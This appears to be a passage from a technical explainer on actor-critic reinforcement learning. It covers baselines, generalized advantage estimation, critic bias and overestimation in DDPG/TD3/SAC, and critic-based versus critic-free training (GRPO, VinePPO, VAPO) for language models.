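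The learned critic fit its training targets well, but its predictions were off from the true values by about 50%. With the usual 2,000 or so steps per update, using the critic as a baseline made the gradient estimates only slightly more consistent than using no baseline, while using nearly true values made them much more consistent. Yet agents trained without a baseline earned little more than a tenth of the reward earned by agents trained with the critic.

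Small improvements in each update could add up over thousands of updates. The baseline may also not explain the whole gap, because removing it in the variance comparison meant using plain returns instead of advantages, which removed bootstrapping too. Ilyas and colleagues themselves asked whether the critic might do more than reduce variance.

### Equal variance, different policies

The usual argument for reducing variance comes from optimization theory. Let g be the estimated gradient of the expected return J, and let L limit how fast the true gradient can change. One update with step size α then improves J on average by at least

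(α − Lα²/2) ‖E[g]‖² − (Lα²/2) Var(g)

A baseline leaves E[g] unchanged, so in this formula it can help only by lowering the variance. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Beyond variance reduction* by comparing baselines with equal variance. For example, b* + ε and b* − ε raise the variance above its minimum by the same amount.

The analysis mainly uses the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales updates so that they don't depend on how the policy is parameterized. The simplest case is a two-armed bandit, which has one state and two actions, called arms. The good arm gives a reward of 1 and the bad arm gives 0. If p is the probability of choosing the good arm and θ is the parameter that raises it, pulling the good arm changes θ by α(1 − b)/p, and pulling the bad arm changes it by αb/(1 − p). The table lists these changes for p = 0.5 and α = 0.1.

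| Baseline | Change in θ after the good arm | Change in θ after the bad arm | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 (the state value) | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.1 |

The baselines −1 and 2 give updates with the same average and variance, but they have opposite effects on what the agent tries next. With −1, both rewards are above the baseline, so whichever arm the agent pulls becomes more probable. A few unlucky pulls of the bad arm make the agent more likely to pull it again, and it may stop trying the good arm. With 2, both rewards are below the baseline, so the agent shifts toward the arm it didn't pull. Chung and colleagues call the first pattern committal and the second non-committal.

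With a baseline of −1, the share of runs that ended on the bad arm rose from 5% to 14% to 22% across three increasing step sizes. Each figure comes from 100 runs of 200 steps.

In a three-armed bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and a starting policy that chose the best arm less than 1% of the time, some runs with the minimum-variance baseline, b*, settled on the arm paying 0.7. This can happen because b* can fall below 0.7, and pulling that arm then makes it more probable. Some runs with b* − 0.5 also settled there, while all runs with b* + 0.5 reached the best arm. With any baseline between 0.7 and 1, the policy would be certain to reach the best arm, despite the baseline's higher variance.

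The state value V^π also did well here, though slowly. As a policy improves, good actions become common and their scores shrink, so b* gives them less weight than V^π does. This makes V^π higher than b*. In the rich room, for example, V^π was 11.6 and b* was 10.4. Using V^π instead of b* adds some variance but makes the policy less likely to commit to an action early.

Chung and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 near the start and one worth 1 in the farthest room. They calculated the action values exactly, so errors in a learned critic couldn't affect the results. With the baseline b* − 1, agents got stuck on policies that reached no goal in time. With higher baselines, agents kept more varied policies and earned more reward, though their policies didn't fully converge to the best route.

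These effects are weaker with the ordinary policy gradient, which PPO's update resembles more closely. Chung and colleagues proved that in the two-armed bandit, the ordinary policy gradient converges to the good arm with any baseline, although it can stay near the bad arm for a long time. In the four rooms, shifting the baseline moderately up or down made little difference, while larger upward shifts kept the policy more varied but lowered its returns. An algorithm can also guard against early commitment by continuing to sample every action often enough.

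### How a value baseline slows commitment

Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) later proved in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* why using the state value as a baseline helps the natural policy gradient. In their analysis, lower variance can't explain the benefit, because the variance grows without limit with or without the baseline. Both variance formulas divide by the action probabilities, and as the policy settles, these approach zero for every action except the preferred one.

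Suppose an agent, by chance, keeps pulling the same mediocre arm. Without a baseline, each pull adds a roughly constant amount to that arm's preference, the number the policy converts into a probability. The chance of trying another arm then shrinks exponentially. If that chance started at 1/2 and halved with each pull, the agent would have a 29% chance of never trying another arm.

With the state value as baseline, each pull in the same streak adds less as the arm's probability approaches 1, because the state value approaches that arm's reward and the difference between them goes to zero. The chance of trying another arm falls no faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of pulls. If that chance were 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the chance of never having tried another arm would be 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which goes to zero. So the agent eventually pulls a better arm. The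 state value then rises above the mediocre arm's reward, and further pulls of that arm make it less probable.

From this, Mei and colleagues proved that the natural policy gradient with a state-value baseline reaches the best policy with probability 1, while without a baseline it can permanently fail to reach it. The proof extends to tasks with many states if training can start in any of them. But the policy can take a very long time to move away from a worse action. In a simulation with 20 arms and very noisy rewards, the policy initially gave 88% probability to an arm worth 0.95, and it needed about 8 million updates to switch to the best arm, worth 0.97.

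The proofs use the true state value, and learned critics remain an open question. The mechanism suggests that the direction of a critic's error matters as well as its size. Suppose the policy almost always pulls an arm with a reward of 0.7. If the critic's output stays at 0.6, every pull increases the policy's preference for that arm by a roughly constant amount, and the exponential commitment returns. If the output stays at 0.8, every pull reduces that preference, and the agent goes back to trying other arms. Explained variance ignores constant errors, so it would not distinguish a critic that is always 0.1 too low from one that is always 0.1 too high.

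## Bootstrapping and advantage estimation

A baseline removes the part of the return that the critic could predict before the action, but later events still add noise. If the commuter takes the back road and then waits ten minutes at a level crossing that both roads lead to, the low return makes the back road less likely to be chosen again, even though the choice of road did not cause the delay.

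Bootstrapping avoids the noise in later rewards by counting only the first few real rewards and using the critic's prediction for the rest, but the critic's errors can then bias the actor's updates.

### The TD error as an estimate of the advantage

The shortest version counts a single real reward and is the TD error from the basic actor-critic loop, δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ). Suppose the critic is exact, so that V̂ = V^π. Averaging over everything that might follow action a in state s gives

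E[δₜ | s, a] = E[rₜ₊₁ + γV^π(sₜ₊₁) | s, a] − V^π(s) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) = A^π(s,a)

An action's value is its average next reward plus the discounted average value of the state it leads to, so the TD error is an unbiased estimate of the advantage when the critic is exact.

If the critic is wrong by e(s) = V̂(s) − V^π(s), the average becomes

E[δₜ | s, a] = A^π(s,a) + γE[e(sₜ₊₁) | s, a] − e(s)

The last term is the same for every action, so it acts like a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged. The middle term depends on where the action leads. If the critic's predictions for the bridge and the motorway slip road are both three minutes too optimistic, the comparison between the roads is still right, but if only the bridge prediction is, the back road gets three minutes of undeserved credit every evening.

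### Longer estimates and their weighted average

An estimate with k real rewards relies less on the critic:

Âₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ + γᵏV̂(sₜ₊ₖ) − V̂(sₜ)

The k-step advantage estimate equals δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹δₜ₊ₖ₋₁, where δₜ is the temporal-difference error at step t, because all the critic's predictions between the first and the last cancel in this sum. A larger k generally reduces bias, since γᵏ shrinks the last prediction's error, but it adds more noise from later events.

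Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, mixed the estimates of all lengths instead of choosing one. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) uses the same weights as the λ-return:

Âₜ = (1 − λ)(Âₜ⁽¹⁾ + λÂₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²Âₜ⁽³⁾ + …) = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The second form follows because the TD error l steps ahead appears in every estimate longer than l steps, and the weights of those estimates add up to λˡ. In practice, a program works backwards from the end of the episode, adding γλ times the next step's estimate to each TD error.

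The formula gives the one-step TD error at λ = 0 and the full return minus V̂(sₜ) at λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline and its errors cause no bias. Values of λ in between trade bias against noise.

### Four decisions and one reward

Suppose the commuter wants to be home before a film starts. The reward is 1 for arriving in time and 0 otherwise, with no intermediate rewards and no discount. A state's value is then the probability of arriving in time. This evening the commuter makes four decisions and arrives in time.

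| Decision | Prediction before | Prediction or reward after | Â at λ = 0 | Â at λ = 0.5 | Â at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the back road | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.0625 | +0.5 |
| Turn into the high street | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.075 | +0.4 |
| Escape by a side street | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.5 | +0.65 | +0.8 |
| Drive past the supermarket | 0.7 | 1 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

For the turn into the high street, the one-, two- and three-step estimates are −0.4, +0.1 and +0.4. At λ = 0.5, the λ-return weights them by ½, ¼ and ¼, giving a combined estimate of −0.075.

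At λ = 1, every decision gets positive credit because the drive arrived in time, even the turn that nearly made it late. Averaging over more evenings would correct this. If the critic is right, only one drive in five arrives in time after that turn, so the turn's estimate is +0.4 on one evening in five and −0.6 on the others, which averages to −0.4. The TD error is already −0.4 on the first evening. The actor can therefore learn from a separate signal for each of the four decisions, although the environment gave only one reward.

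Some of that credit may still reflect luck. For example, the prediction might have risen from 0.2 to 0.7 because a traffic light happened to change. This problem doesn't arise when a language model writes an answer, because the chosen token fully determines the next state. However, the critics that Wang and colleagues tested were far from exact.

Schulman and colleagues also describe GAE as a change to the rewards, in which the TD errors become the new rewards and λ becomes an extra discount. With an exact critic, an action affects the average of only the first new reward, because the critic's next prediction already includes the action's later consequences, so the extra discount removes mostly noise. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.96, GAE gives little weight to TD errors more than about 20 steps ahead. With γ alone, the cutoff would be about 100 steps.

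Lowering either γ or λ reduces noise, but the two are not interchangeable. If the goal is the undiscounted total reward, lowering γ causes bias even with a perfect critic, because it changes what the critic predicts. Lowering λ causes bias only when the critic is wrong.

### Choosing λ

Schulman and colleagues varied both parameters while training simulated robots with TRPO. On the cart-pole task, λ between 0.92 and 0.99 worked best, averaged over 21 runs. For a two-legged robot with 10 controlled joints, the best range was 0.96 to 0.99, and the robot had a fast, stable gait after the equivalent of 5.8 days of practice. A four-legged robot also did better with λ = 0.96 than with λ = 0 or no learned critic. When the two-legged robot learned to stand up from the floor, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well. One-step estimates were too biased and performed poorly.

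With a fixed λ, advantage estimates depend more on the critic as episodes get longer. At the start of a 1,000-token answer, λ = 0.95 gives the full-return estimate a weight of 0.95⁹⁹⁹, or about 10⁻²², so the final reward has almost no direct effect on what the model learns about the first tokens. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule from earlier work that sets λ = 1 − 1/(cH), where H is the episode's length and c is a constant. With c = 1.5, the full-return estimate has a weight of about 0.51 at the first token, however long the answer is.

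### What a wrong critic costs

Suppose an agent has two actions, X and Y. X leads to a state where the final reward is 0 or 2 with equal chance, and Y leads to a state where it is always 0.8. X is better by 0.2 on average, but its rewards have a standard deviation of 1. After n trials of X, the standard error of its average reward is 1/√n, so an actor relying on sampled returns needs about 100 trials of X before the 0.2 difference equals two standard errors.

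A correct critic outputs 1 for the state after X and 0.8 for the state after Y, so one trial of each action shows the difference. But if the critic outputs 0.6 for the state after X instead, the one-step estimate favors Y by 0.2 every time. While the critic stays wrong, training the actor on more data strengthens its preference for Y.

With generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the estimate for X is (1 − λ) times the critic's output plus λ times the final reward, minus the baseline. The table shows how many trials of X the actor needs before X's lead equals two standard errors.

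| λ | Correct critic | Critic that outputs 0.6 after X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Never: Y looks better by 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 25 | Never: X and Y look equal |
| 0.75 | 56 | 225 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

At λ = 0.75, the wrong critic no longer reverses the preference, but it halves X's apparent lead, so the actor needs more trials than it would without bootstrapping. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise because bias can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited samples, while noise increases the number of samples needed.

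Wei and colleagues measured this kind of bias in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They estimated the true gradient from about two million episodes and compared its direction with the average direction of each of several estimators. Throughout the measured period, every PPO estimator that bootstrapped was less aligned with the true gradient than an estimator without a critic, though usually less noisy. Alignment fell most with the heaviest bootstrapping as training went on. Larger batches reduce noise but don't correct this misalignment.

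The critic can correct its error if the agent keeps trying X. With a step size of 0.1 and real final rewards as targets, its average prediction would rise from 0.6 to above 0.8 after seven visits. But if the actor stops choosing X before then, the error remains. Whether the error is corrected depends on whether the critic or the actor learns faster.

### When actor and critic provably converge

Konda and Tsitsiklis (2000) proved in *Actor-Critic Algorithms* that an actor and a critic learning at the same time can converge under two main conditions.

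One condition for convergence is that the critic learns faster than the actor. If αₖ and βₖ are the step sizes of the actor and the critic at update k, each must have an infinite sum, their squares must have finite sums, and the ratio αₖ/βₖ must go to zero. For example, αₖ = 1/k and βₖ = 1/k^(2/3) meet these requirements, and make the actor's steps a tenth the size of the critic's after a thousand updates and a hundredth after a million. The policy eventually becomes almost fixed relative to the critic, so the critic can settle on the right predictions for it before it changes much.

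The other condition is that the critic's features are compatible with the policy. The critic in the proof is linear, meaning it predicts action values as a weighted sum of features. Weighted sums of these features must also be able to reproduce the policy's scores, which are the derivatives of ln π with respect to each of the actor's parameters. The true policy gradient depends on the action values only through their average products with these scores, so critic errors that leave those averages unchanged do not bias the gradient estimate.

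In the two-room example, a compatible critic can predict rewards poorly and still give the exact policy gradient. The rewards for A and B were 12 and 10 in the rich room and 2 and 0 in the poor room, and the score was +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The critic can have a single weight w and output w times the score. The best fit is w = 2, which gives +1 for A and −1 for B in both rooms. These predictions are off by 11 in the rich room and by 1 in the poor room. The average of prediction times score is still 0.5, the true gradient, because the predictions for A and B differ by 2, just as the rewards do in each room.

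Sutton, McAllester and colleagues independently reached the same condition in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. They showed that the error left after the best compatible fit does not affect the gradient. They also pointed out that such a critic estimates advantages, since its outputs average zero in every state. A footnote credits Tsitsiklis with observing that linear critics may be the only kind that can meet the condition.

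Under these and some technical conditions, Konda and Tsitsiklis proved that if the critic learns from full returns (λ = 1), the policy gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero, and converges to zero if the actor's parameters also stay bounded. In practice this usually means a local optimum, which needn't be the best policy. The guarantee is weaker with λ below 1, where the gradient repeatedly falls below any chosen threshold provided λ is close enough to 1 for that threshold. They still expected bootstrapping to work better in practice because it is less noisy.

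Deep actor-critic systems break most of these conditions. Their critics are nonlinear networks that learn their own features. Those features aren't guaranteed to be compatible with the actor, and a policy with a million parameters could need a million features that change at every update. Engineers often give the critic a higher learning rate than the actor, but the ratio of the actor's rate to the critic's doesn't go to zero. Wei and colleagues trained their language-model critics at 2.5 and 5 times the actor's rate. Many algorithms also train on stored data from older policies, while the proof assumes a single run under the current policy. Deep systems can still learn well without the guarantee, but a lasting error like the 0.6 after X remains possible.

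### Actors that follow the critic's slope

In PPO, the critic scores only states that the agent has reached. Some algorithms rely on the critic much more heavily. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, has a critic Q̂(s,a) that predicts action values and an actor μ(s) that outputs a single action, such as a set of joint torques. The actor's update is

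θ ← θ + α ∇ₐQ̂(s,a) ∇μ(s), evaluated at a = μ(s)

The factor ∇ₐQ̂ measures how the critic's output changes with the action, and ∇μ measures how the action changes with the actor's parameters. The update contains no sampled return. If the critic's output rises with speed, the actor learns to drive faster.

Q-learning needs the action with the highest predicted value, but it can't compare every action when actions are continuous. Even three settings for each of a robot arm's seven joints make 2,187 combinations. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains an actor to output a high-scoring action directly. It can also reuse old experience many times, because the critic can learn about the current policy from actions that an earlier policy took. DDPG learned more than 20 simulated physics tasks with the same hyperparameters.

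The actor now depends on the critic's slope, which can be wrong even where its prediction is right. Suppose the commuter's return on the motorway includes time and fuel, and is −20 − (a − 90)²/100 at a speed of a km/h, so 90 is best. The critic adds an error of 0.2(a − 90) to this return. At 90 km/h its prediction is right, but its slope is 0.2 instead of 0. The actor therefore speeds up until it reaches the critic's peak at 100 km/h, where the critic predicts −19 and the true return is −21. If the error were −0.2(a − 90) instead, the actor would slow down to 80 km/h, with the same predicted and true returns. Whichever way the error slopes, the actor moves to a speed where the critic overestimates the return.

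Soft actor-critic (SAC) reduces this dependence. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), the actor outputs a probability distribution over actions, and its objective rewards randomness as well as return. In each state, the actor is trained toward action probabilities proportional to exp(Q̂(s,a)/τ), where the temperature τ sets the weight on randomness. The actor therefore keeps trying actions that the critic scores almost as high as the best one. Critic errors still affect the actor. At a temperature of 0.2, overrating an action by 0.4 multiplies its target odds by e², or about 7. Haarnoja and colleagues found SAC considerably more stable than DDPG, which they describe as extremely difficult to stabilize.

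### Why predicted values drift upward

The highest of several noisy predictions tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the critic's error for each is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. The higher prediction is 11 three times out of four and 9 otherwise, so it averages 10.5, although the errors average zero. Bootstrapping then adds the extra 0.5, multiplied by the discount factor, to the target for the previous state.

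Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that following the critic's slope can similarly lead to overestimation. They compared two small actor updates of the same size, the first based on the learned critic and the second on the true action values. The critic's estimate for the first updated policy is at least as high as its estimate for the second, but the first policy's true value is no higher than the second's. So if the critic doesn't underestimate the second policy, it must either overestimate the first or match its true value.

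"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" tested DDPG on two simulated walking tasks, comparing the critic's average output over 10,000 states with returns from 1,000 episodes. The critic clearly overestimated these returns. The policy learns to choose overrated actions more often, and the critic's next targets are computed from the policy's actions, so the policy and critic can make each other's errors worse.

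DDPG limits this by computing the critic's targets with target networks, which are slowly changing copies of the actor and the critic. Fujimoto and colleagues tested different copying speeds on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The critic's values converged at every speed they tried when the policy was fixed, but diverged under fast copying when the actor was learning from the critic. They therefore updated the actor once for every two critic updates, a practical version of Konda and Tsitsiklis's condition that the critic should learn faster than the actor.

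### Taking the lower of two critics

Double Q-learning, an older remedy, uses one critic to choose the action and another to evaluate it. In the example with two equal actions, an independent second critic would give the chosen action the correct average of 10. But Fujimoto and colleagues' two critics learned from the same stored data and from each other's predictions, so their errors were related and some overestimation remained.

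Their algorithm, twin delayed DDPG (TD3), trains two critics and uses the lower prediction in the target for both:

y = r + γ min(Q̂₁(s′,a′), Q̂₂(s′,a′))

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the target actor's action there, plus a little noise that keeps the actor from exploiting narrow peaks in the critic's output. If the critics' errors were independent, taking the lower prediction would give the chosen action an average estimate of 9.75, which is slightly too low. This average falls as the critics' errors vary more, so TD3 also favors states whose values the critics predict consistently.

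The table compares average returns over ten runs of a million steps.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 with the lower of two critics | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Double Q-learning instead | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Neither | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |

The lower-of-two rule helped much more on three robots than on HalfCheetah. When Fujimoto and colleagues added only this rule to their tuned version of DDPG, returns rose from 564 to 3,819 on Ant but fell from 8,401 to 6,470 on HalfCheetah.

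SAC uses the same rule and also trains its actor on the lower of the two predictions. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the algorithm, reports that SAC could learn even a 21-dimensional humanoid task with a single critic, but that two critics made training much faster, especially on harder tasks.

Fujimoto and colleagues argued that underestimation is far preferable to overestimation, because the actor avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread their errors. But in the earlier example, X was underrated, and avoiding it was the mistake. Recent work is more divided, and *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) cites evidence that the underestimation from Double Q-learning can slow learning and do more harm than overestimation. Its method trains two value functions on partly overlapping data, and adjusting the overlap moves the bias smoothly between negative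 and positive.

*Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines two critics with two actors and uses one setting to control the bias. The method outperformed the benchmarks in the paper's tests, and whether overestimation or underestimation helped depended on the environment. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that methods like TD3 still overestimate, but cites theoretical results that some overestimation can be useful. One plausible reason is that the actor tries overrated actions, which produces the data to correct their values, but may never try underrated ones.

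Taking the lower of two critics' predictions is a useful default for actors that follow the critic's gradient. The predictions are still inaccurate, because this method replaces overestimation with underestimation, which often does less damage but does more on some tasks.

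## What is lost when the critic is removed

Language models have provided a large test of a critic's value. Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, trained without one, showed strong reasoning in 2025. Other researchers then repaired the critic and compared the results of training with and without it.

### One average for the whole answer

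Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, replaces the critic with extra sampling. For each prompt, the current model writes G answers, and a reward model or an automatic checker gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer i is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token of the answer gets this same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question.

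Suppose a model writes four answers to a prompt and only one is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each token of the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each token of the wrong ones gets −0.58. If all four answers fail, or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the actor learns nothing from that prompt. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division because dividing changes how much weight different prompts receive. With one correct answer out of four, its advantages are +0.75 and −0.25.

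The group's mean reward is a baseline that estimates the state value of the prompt. It includes each answer's own reward, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action, but this does little harm. Wei and colleagues show that, without the division, it only multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G for a group of G answers. With four answers, the average update is three-quarters of the true gradient and points in the same direction.

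GRPO has no estimate for any state after the prompt. In the earlier example of a commuter hurrying home for a film, the four decisions changed the chance of arriving in time by +0.1, −0.4, +0.5 and +0.3. These changes add up to +0.5, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.5. *OPPO* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) derives the same identity for language models: the exact advantages of all the tokens sum to the final reward minus the prompt's value. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation would give each of the four decisions +0.5, including the turn that nearly made the commuter late.

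As with λ = 1, this credit still gives the right update on average, because subtracting the starting value instead of the current one shifts the credit of every choice at a given point by the same amount. But the actor needs more evenings to learn that the turn is bad.

### Why developers dropped the critic

Developers removed the critic partly to save memory. A language model's critic is typically another model of about the same size, as *DeepSeekMath* and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) note. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the critic and the data its optimizer stores take up 112 gigabytes. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, so generating the extra text offsets part of the savings.

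Another reason for removing the critic was doubt about its accuracy. The reward usually arrives only at the last token, which *DeepSeekMath* suggests may make it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate PPO's critic was on school and competition mathematics. They estimated the true chance of success after each step of a solution by having the model complete the solution from that step 256 times. With a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, the share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of this estimate started low and rose to about 65%. For most of the training, the critic was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Its explained variance was nevertheless between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally suggest a good critic.

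VinePPO keeps the rest of PPO but replaces the critic with sampling. At each step of a solution, the model writes nine continuations, and the share that succeed becomes the value estimate. This works because a language model can restart from any point if it receives the text so far. The estimates are unbiased but noisy, with a standard error of 0.17 when the true chance of success is one half and no error when success or failure is certain. Between 70% and 90% of the estimates were within 0.05 of the true value.

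VinePPO's updates took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. It still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took on the larger model and one-third on the smaller. Because the two methods differed only in their value estimates, the result shows that accurate credit for individual steps justified the slower updates, and that PPO's learned critic wasn't providing it.

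### Repairing the critic

With standard settings, PPO can fail completely on long solutions. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and less accurate, which the researchers traced to two faults in the critic.

Developers often initialize the critic from a reward model, which is a bad starting point because a reward model is trained to score only finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. The critic's output therefore rises as an answer gets longer, even if the chance of success stays the same, which makes the TD errors too high. A token's advantage adds up the errors from that point on, so early tokens get more undeserved credit than late ones, and the actor learns to write shorter answers.

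The critic also learned too little from real outcomes. Its training targets used λ = 0.95, so for the early part of a long answer, it learned almost entirely from its own predictions at later points, including their errors.

Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) fixes the first fault by freezing the actor at the start and training the critic on complete returns. It fixes the second by using λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the actor's advantages. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the model trained with PPO solved 5.6% of problems, compared with 35.8% for GRPO and 41.9% for VC-PPO. With twice the limit, the figures were 38.9% for GRPO and 48.8% for VC-PPO.

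VC-PPO solved 41.9% of problems when the actor's λ was 0.99 and 41.3% when it was 0.95. With λ = 1, where the critic is just a baseline, it solved only 29.4%, which is worse than GRPO. In this experiment, training with a critic beat using GRPO's group average only when the actor also bootstrapped from the critic.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), from the same team, introduced the length-adaptive rule that Wei and colleagues later used, λ = 1 − 1/(kH), for an answer of H tokens and a constant k. The weights 1, λ, λ², … add up to 1/(1 − λ), which equals kH under this rule. An advantage therefore depends mostly on TD errors over a fixed fraction of the answer, whatever its length. With *VAPO*'s k of 0.05, λ is 0.98 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one, so the advantage depends mostly on roughly the next 50 and 500 tokens, respectively.

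The table shows what happened on AIME 2024 when the team removed one repair at a time.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| DAPO, a refined form of GRPO | 50 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

Removing any one of the three critic repairs put VAPO below DAPO, which has no critic. The full system beat DAPO by 10 points, but that lead can't be credited to the critic alone, because four of VAPO's seven changes to PPO don't involve the critic. One of those four, extra training to imitate correct answers, added about 6 points.

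### A critic that reasons before it scores

An ordinary critic reads a partial answer and outputs a number in a single pass through the network. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that one pass may not be enough. Some value functions need long chains of dependent calculations, and a transformer of fixed depth probably can't do these in one pass, whatever its size. This is a worst-case argument, so it doesn't prove that the values of ordinary mathematics solutions are that hard to compute.

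Their experiments fit the argument. They trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict whether one fixed actor would succeed, with ten runs at each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied widely between runs.

The critic in Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC) is a language model that writes out its reasoning before scoring a partial answer from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the actor's size and recent success rate, because a stronger actor is more likely to succeed from the same partial answer. These critics were more accurate than ordinary critics at every size, and their accuracy rose with size. They picked the best of eight possible continuations 33.2% of the time, compared with 20.4% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for guessing.

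GenAC's critic samples the words it outputs, so REINFORCE can train it like an actor. The critic is rewarded only for accurate prediction, and its reward is 1 − (r − v̂)², where r is the actor's final reward and v̂ is the critic's score divided by 10.

GenAC's much better critic improved the actor only modestly. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.90% with GenAC, 50.39% with VC-PPO and 50.22% with GRPO, which has no critic. Most of the improvement came from two of the six benchmarks, and each iteration used about 2.1 times the computing resources of a standard PPO iteration.

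### Why batch size matters

Most of these comparisons used a single batch size, which is the number of complete attempts used for each update of the actor. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (November 2026), Wei and colleagues varied the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

They used four kinds of task:

- **Pendulum**, where the agent swings up a pole and balances it, with episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions and batches from 4 to 65,536.
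- **HalfCheetah**, the simulated runner, with the same episode lengths and range of batches.
- **Mathematics**, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and batches from 4 to 4,096.
- **Terminal tasks**, where a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model completes jobs by typing commands into a computer over as many as 64 turns, with batches from 128 to 2,048.

In Pendulum and HalfCheetah, the agent received its total reward only at the end of an episode, much as a language model does. PPO and GRPO trained the actor on the same objective but calculated advantages differently. PPO used the length-adaptive rule with k set to 0.1 (heavy bootstrapping), 0.5 (medium) or 1.5 (light). At the first step of a long episode, these settings give the full return a weight of about 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51, respectively. VAPO sets k to 0.05, which is heavier bootstrapping than any of these.

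The study explains the effect of batch size with a simple model. Modern optimizers largely ignore the length of a gradient, so mainly its direction matters. Let μ be the average of a method's gradient estimates, and let c be the cosine of the angle between μ and the true gradient. If the estimates are unbiased, c is 1. Bias that changes the direction of μ lowers c. The noise scale ν is the variance of the estimate from a single attempt, divided by the squared length of μ.

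A batch of B attempts gives μ plus some random noise. The part that points along the true gradient has an average length of c‖μ‖. Noise adds to the total length, whose average square is ‖μ‖²(1 + ν/B). Dividing the first length by the square root of the second gives the expected cosine, approximately:

c / √(1 + ν/B)

The formula is approximate because it treats the total length as constant, although the length varies somewhat from batch to batch. A larger batch shrinks ν/B but can't raise the cosine above c.

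The table illustrates this with invented values. GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. PPO with heavy bootstrapping has c = 0.8 and ν = 280, and PPO with light bootstrapping has c = 0.98 and ν = 600.

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

Setting two of the expected cosines equal gives the batch size at which GRPO catches up:

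B* = (c²_PPO ν_GRPO − c²_GRPO ν_PPO) / (c²_GRPO − c²_PPO)

For heavy bootstrapping, this is (0.64 × 1,000 − 280) / 0.36 = 1,000. For light bootstrapping, it is about 9,100. Beyond that point, GRPO's lead cannot exceed 0.02, which could easily look like a tie in a real experiment.

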